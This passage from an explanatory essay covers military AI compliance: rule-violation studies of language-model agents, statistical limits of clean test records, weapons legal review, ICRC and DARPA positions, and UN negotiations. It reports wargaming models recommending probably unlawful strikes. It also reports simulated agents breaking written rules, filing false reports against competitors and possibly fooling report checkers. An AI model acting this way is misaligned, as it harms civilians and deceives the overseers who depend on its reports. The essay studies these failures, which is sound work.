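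The civilian column is meant to measure breaches of distinction, the duty to attack only military objectives. The study gives each type of target a fixed label, but under the law an object's status depends on what it is, where it is and how the enemy uses it. A commercial airport from which fighter aircraft operate could be a lawful target, but the study would count a strike on it as a breach. For the same reason, "dual-use" isn't a legal category. Drinkall also points out that only people can break humanitarian law, so the counts measure how often a model suggests actions that would probably be unlawful if a commander approved them.

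Another measure gives each dual-use or civilian target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on three historical attacks of the same kind. The figure is 5 for a bridge, 64 for a commercial airport and 221 for a residential city. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test that ended after four turns would therefore have made all three models look more restrained than they were over a whole crisis.

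The figures are modelled on a threshold US forces have used in their rules of engagement. In Iraq in 2003, a strike with an expected death toll above 30 reportedly needed approval from the defence secretary or the president. Every civilian target on Drinkall's list exceeds 30, so a runtime governor with only this rule would have referred all the civilian strikes to a person. But in a real war, someone would first have to estimate the toll.

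Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many strikes may have encouraged violence. The study has no human players for comparison, and because its models date from 2024 and 2025, the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The models received no training against unlawful strikes, so the results describe how they behave before such training.

### When agents enforce the rules on each other

If language-model agents break rules they have read, an operator may want to sanction them while they are in use. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied a system in which agents report one another for violations. They simulated competition between marketing agents on social media, between chatbot services, and between fishing fleets on a shared lake. Each environment had written rules based on real policies, such as a ban on deceptive advertising, and a reported agent could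 lose its place and all further reward.

Half the agents in each simulation were "bad". Some had instructions to win at all costs, while others had extra training on harmful advice and insecure code, which had nothing to do with marketing or fishing. The agents with this harmful training broke the rules substantially more often than agents trained on good advice and secure code. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, they also filed false reports against competitors. When every report led to removal, these simulations lost good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, most reports by agents with the harmful training were accurate, perhaps because removing an agent that overfished also protected their own catch.

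This is another gap between a rule and its purpose, but here the agents exploit the enforcement procedure. Checking each report with a small language model helped in all 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent. Removing agents whose reports failed the check worked very well in some combinations, but in one it did worse than removing agents at random, partly because it removed agents for honest mistakes.

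The most reliable system gave each agent a reputation that determined how much its reports counted:

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f))

Here v is the number of reports that passed the check, f is the number that failed, and k sets the severity. Every agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. With k at 3, one false report halves that reputation, and six accurate reports restore it. After two false reports, restoring it takes 18 accurate ones. This system ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations.

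Real agents don't divide neatly into good and bad, as they do in the simulations. A capable agent might also learn to fool the model that checks the reports. Removal is a sanction on an agent already in use and doesn't retrain the agent's underlying model, so another copy could behave in the same way.

None of these three studies trains a language model with penalties for breaking rules, so they can't show how many violations would remain after such training. Ye and Steinhardt's results do suggest that training in one area can change how an agent treats rules in another. False reports became more common as harmful training data rose from 1,000 to 20,000 examples. The effect of penalties in simulated offices might also carry over to other settings, but testing this would need a separate experiment with rules the agent hadn't met in training. That experiment couldn't rely on the agent's own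 account of its actions, because penalising detected violations can teach an agent to conceal them.

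## How can compliance be shown to those who approve a system?

The people who decide whether to deploy a trained agent have seldom trained it themselves. A military lawyer has to judge whether its use would be lawful, and a commander has to decide whether to rely on it for a particular mission. Neither can find the encoded rule by reading a neural network's weights, and the agent's own reports may be false, so both depend heavily on test results.

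### What a clean test record establishes

Suppose the survey drone makes 3,000 independent test flights and never enters the protected zone. Its true violation rate could still be above zero. If the drone enters the zone on a fraction p of its flights, the chance of n clean flights in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

When n is 3,000, the chance of a clean record falls to 5% at a violation rate p of about 0.1%. Statisticians call this rate the 95% upper bound, because a drone with any higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of a clean record. For large n, the bound is roughly 3/n. At a rate of 0.1%, 10,000 similar flights would produce about ten violations, so a drone with a perfect test record could still intrude on a hospital ten times over those flights. A single violation in the 3,000 tests would have raised the bound to about 0.16%.

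Strict limits require many test flights. Lowering the bound on the violation rate to one in a million takes three million flights without a violation, which at 20 minutes each is more than a century of continuous flying. A simulator can run that many, but the bound then applies to the simulated valley, which may differ from the real one.

The formula for bounding a collision rate from collision-free runs assumes that the runs are independent. In Krasowski and Althoff's generated encounters, the masked ship agents had no collisions in 6,000 runs, which suggests an upper bound of 0.05%. But those runs came from ten trained copies, each tested in the same 600 encounters. If the encounter largely determines the outcome, there are only about 600 independent observations, and the bound is nearer 0.5%.

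Choosing between candidates weakens the evidence too. Suppose a team trains 20 policies that all have a true violation rate of 0.1% per flight, tests each on 3,000 flights, and submits one that recorded no violations. Each policy has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Seeing only that policy's results would mislead an approver. Tangri and Calliess divide their error budget among successive tests for the same reason.

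Even a correct bound holds only for the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose the drone violates the rule on 4% of flights in strong wind and never otherwise, and 2% of test flights are in strong wind. Its overall violation rate is 0.08%, which is within the bound, and it has about a 9% chance of completing the test without a violation. If the operator then flies it only in strong wind, 10,000 flights will produce about 400 violations. The test included only 60 flights in strong wind, which is too few to establish a bound below about 5% for those conditions, even with no violations.

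The bound also stops applying when the policy changes. If an engineer retrains the drone with a smaller penalty, the 3,000 clean flights are not a test of the new policy. An agent that keeps learning in use has a new policy after every update. A new position estimator or a heavier camera can also invalidate the bound, because either can change how the drone behaves under the same policy.

Unlike the weather, an enemy in war looks for the drone's weak points, and one who finds a situation in which the agent fails can create it repeatedly. Testing on a random sample of encounters gives little protection against this.

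### The legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the protocol to review any new weapon they study, develop, acquire or adopt. They must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined but requires legal reviews under its own policy.

The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025, updated 2026) examines how existing law applies to autonomous weapon systems. It defines these as weapons that, once a person has activated them, select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. They strike when their sensors detect something that fits a general target profile, such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle, so the user doesn't know exactly what they will hit, or when and where.

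By this definition, a landmine is an autonomous weapon. A missile that steers itself to a target a person has chosen is not, and neither is the unarmed survey drone. Penalised training could teach a weapon's navigation software to keep out of a zone without making the weapon autonomous in this sense.

Armed forces already use autonomous weapons, mostly against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and with a human supervisor. These weapons need not use machine learning, and the ICRC's account of current practice mentions none trained with penalties for predicted violations. There seems to be no public record of a fielded system trained this way, but one may exist, since armed forces rarely publish their training methods.

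A reviewer must be satisfied that the weapon is lawful in its normal or expected circumstances of use. The ICRC says this requires the reviewer to be able to understand, predict and explain what the weapon will do. The law prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, which nobody can direct at a specific military objective or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. If a system is so opaque that its user can't understand, predict or explain its output, the ICRC considers using it equivalent to firing blind.

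Learning after activation makes this worse, because the weapon may then apply force in circumstances and ways that its user did not foresee. In discussing learning systems, the ICRC also considers complex swarms, whose behaviour people can forecast only as probabilities. It doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of such a system, and concludes that machine-learning weapons of this kind would probably be indiscriminate by nature.

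This is a problem for anybody who hopes to win approval with a violation rate, because that rate is itself a probability. An autonomous weapon's errors differ from the scatter of artillery shells, although a developer could reply that every weapon's outcomes vary and that armies use artillery based on its measured dispersion. A gunner chooses the point around which the shells scatter, but an autonomous weapon that errs may attack a different object altogether, perhaps several kilometres from the one its user intended.

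A policy trained with penalties can avoid one of the ICRC's objections, because its developer can train it in simulation and freeze it before anyone activates the weapon. The policy is still opaque, because a lawyer can read the encoded rule that shaped the training but not what the network learned from it. A long test record helps to predict the network's behaviour but doesn't explain it. Keeping the rule checker in the finished system as a runtime governor would give the reviewer readable rules, but only for the actions it checks. The ICRC sets no numerical threshold for how much understanding is enough, so two reviewers could reach different conclusions about the same network.

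States must also repeat the review when a modification alters a weapon's function or effects. The ICRC applies this to machine-learning software that changes how a weapon selects or attacks targets. Retraining a targeting policy would usually qualify, so a new policy needs both a new test and a new review. A developer who retrained every week would need weekly reviews, and reviews done that quickly may miss problems that slower ones would find.

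### What a reviewer can't decide in advance

A weapon can pass its review and still be used in an unlawful attack. For example, a weapon may reliably attack a certain type of troop carrier, but if its user activates it where civilian vehicles could be expected to trigger it, the attack is indiscriminate.

In the ICRC's view, a commander must assess every possible strike before activating the weapon, across the whole area and period in which it will be active, and must account for foreseeable changes between activation and the strike. An average violation rate isn't enough for this, because the commander has to assess a particular place and time. The ICRC thinks such an assessment is possible only if strict constraints keep the number of potential outcomes small.

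It wants a new treaty to impose those constraints. The treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and all those that target people. It would limit other autonomous weapons' types of target, duration and area of operation, and number of strikes. Forces could use these weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, and a person would have to be able to supervise the weapons and switch them off.

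The limits on area, duration and number of strikes are clear-cut, so a developer could penalise predicted breaches during training. It is harder for a program to check whether civilians are present. The ICRC also warns that neither features such as automatic deactivation nor a commander's instructions before an attack are enough on their own to satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions.

### A score for legal and ethical readiness

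Test engineers and commanders need something easier to use than a treaty. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues propose "autonomous readiness levels" that summarise how far a weapon can comply with the law and with wider ethical standards on a given type of mission. Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, works at Georgia Tech, and two of his co-authors work for the defence company Lockheed Martin.

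The weapon would receive a score for each of the US Department of Defense's five principles for artificial intelligence (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable). Each score starts with a number. Zero means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it meets the legal minimum as defined by a military lawyer, and higher numbers represent percentage improvements over that minimum. An optional letter after the number marks abilities beyond what the law requires. For example, A stands for "double intention", the principle that a soldier should actively try to reduce civilian harm, even if that requires some sacrifice.

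Three assessments feed into the levels:

- **Ethical difficulty** describes the mission, for instance an air attack near a hospital.
- **Ethical capability** describes the weapon on paper, using evidence from its design, its stated abilities and its earlier tests.
- **Ethical activity** describes what the weapon does in many simulated variants of the mission.

The evaluators fix the first two before the simulation starts, and only the third depends on the weapon's behaviour. To score this behaviour, they start with the claim that the weapon acts ethically and split it into smaller and smaller claims, until simulation data can support or refute each one. The paper's worked example is the convoy scenario from Arkin's demonstration of the governor.

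Testers, commanders and operators would use the levels to decide whether to deploy the weapon on that type of mission. Tying the score to a mission is an advantage because a general certificate would encourage people to use the weapon in untested conditions. The levels could also apply to a policy trained with penalties, since the simulation scores behaviour however it was produced.

The proposal is at an early stage. Arkin and colleagues give no formula for combining the three assessments and report no scores for any weapon. It is also unclear what a percentage improvement in legal compliance would mean. If 1 means that the weapon obeys the law, a weapon that obeys it in 99.9% of simulated missions could score 1 or 0, depending on the compliance rate the lawyer requires, so the hardest legal judgement is again an input to the calculation.

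The definitions also need work. The paper summarises proportionality as avoiding more force than the objective requires, but Additional Protocol I requires expected civilian harm to be weighed against the military advantage. A weapon could use the least force that would destroy its target and still cause excessive civilian harm, and it would pass if the scoring followed the paper's summary.

### The programme behind the levels

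The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, funded this work. The levels come from its *ASIMOV* programme, which is developing benchmarks for the ethical difficulty of military tasks and for the readiness of autonomous systems to perform them. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts that December, including one for Lockheed Martin. The programme does not build weapons or design algorithms for them. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said the agency didn't know whether the programme's aim was possible.

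The New Republic reports that DARPA's 2024 budget request included $5 million for the programme, with $22 million to follow in 2025. Keller reports in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* that the programme has two phases and lasts 24 months. If that period began when the contracts were announced, the work would finish around December 2026. As of January 2026, DARPA's own description gave no end date, and it isn't publicly clear whether the programme is still on schedule.

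### Who approves autonomous weapons in the United States

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't mean a person has to approve every strike. Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before forces receive it. One exemption covers supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks. The directive also calls for realistic testing and more testing after a system changes.

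The directive still appeared to be in force in May 2026. The Cipher Brief quotes Senator Joni Ernst as saying at a Senate hearing that month that the department was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". She also said that funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group would rise from $225 million to $55 billion in a year. The group is meant to develop, test and field large numbers of uncrewed systems quickly. Growth on that scale would put heavy pressure on any approval process that relies on long tests and individual review.

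Suppliers have also tried to set limits. The AI company Anthropic refused to let the department use its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens, and the department rejected those terms on 27 February 2026. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats this as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The dispute alone doesn't support that conclusion, because a department can refuse a contractor's restrictions and still apply its own directive. But without the contractor's restrictions, more depends on the department's internal reviewers.

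### The negotiations in Geneva

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Instead, a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

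Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). A month earlier, 163 states had voted for a call to negotiate an instrument. That vote took place in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto.

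Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Three days later, its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no weapon or technology should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (*ICRC president*, 2026).

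For now, each state applies the existing law through its own reviews. If the experts' text set numerical limits on area and duration, developers in different countries could train and test against the same limits. Each developer would have to decide what the text meant in practice if it required only "human control".

### Could a machine follow the law better than a soldier?

Arkin is the best-known advocate of the view that a machine could obey the rules of war better than soldiers do. Soldiers get tired, frightened and angry, and some commit crimes in revenge for dead friends. A machine doesn't tire or feel fear, anger or a desire for revenge. It also has less need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire in situations where waiting might get a soldier killed. It applies the same encoded rule in every encounter, and it can keep a full record for investigators. Arkin and colleagues present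 their readiness levels as a way to reduce civilian harm.

This argument doesn't require the machine to be a moral agent. Arkin writes that, to a roboticist, autonomy simply means delegating decisions to a machine that a human has programmed in advance. The machine doesn't have to be perfect either. If soldiers at a checkpoint wrongly opened fire in one encounter in 500, and a machine did so in one in 1,000, replacing the soldiers with the machine would halve the number of wrongful shootings.

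Arkin and colleagues don't offer such a comparison, which would have to put both through the same encounters. Consistency also has a drawback. Unlike soldiers, who make different mistakes, all copies of a policy have the same flaws, so one unusual vehicle or enemy trick could make a whole fleet fail on the same day.

Against this, the ICRC points out that Additional Protocol I addresses some of its duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who must judge whether the attack is lawful and remain accountable for that judgement. A machine can carry out technical tasks, but in the ICRC's view people cannot delegate the legal determination to it. The legal definitions of a combatant and a military objective also depend on context and values that no formula fully captures. A fighter who is wounded or surrenders gains protection at once, and a program has to recognise this from widely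 varying human behaviour.

The ICRC and advocates of autonomous weapons disagree less about attacks on purely military objects, such as radars at sea, than about attacks on people in cities. The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack purely military objects under restrictions, and the encoded rules for such targets can be short. Advocates could accept those restrictions today and still hope to widen the permitted uses as the evidence improved. The ICRC wants to prohibit attacks on people regardless of test results.

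A lower error rate doesn't meet the ICRC's objection, because the objection is about who must make the judgement. But the error rate still matters. If good evidence showed that a machine harmed fewer civilians, insisting on a human decision would lead to more deaths. The law requires attackers to choose the feasible means that minimise incidental harm to civilians. The ICRC reads this as a reason to prefer weapons that let a person intervene, but a lawyer with good evidence that a machine would cause less harm could use the same duty to argue for the machine.

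Responsibility is harder to transfer than a task. Suppose a weapon has passed 3,000 clean tests, and its commander uses it 10,000 times under the test conditions, knowing that about ten violations are possible. If one occurs, the commander can at least show what the evidence was and why it applied. A commander who moved the same weapon from open sea to a city could not do so, because the tests never covered that use.
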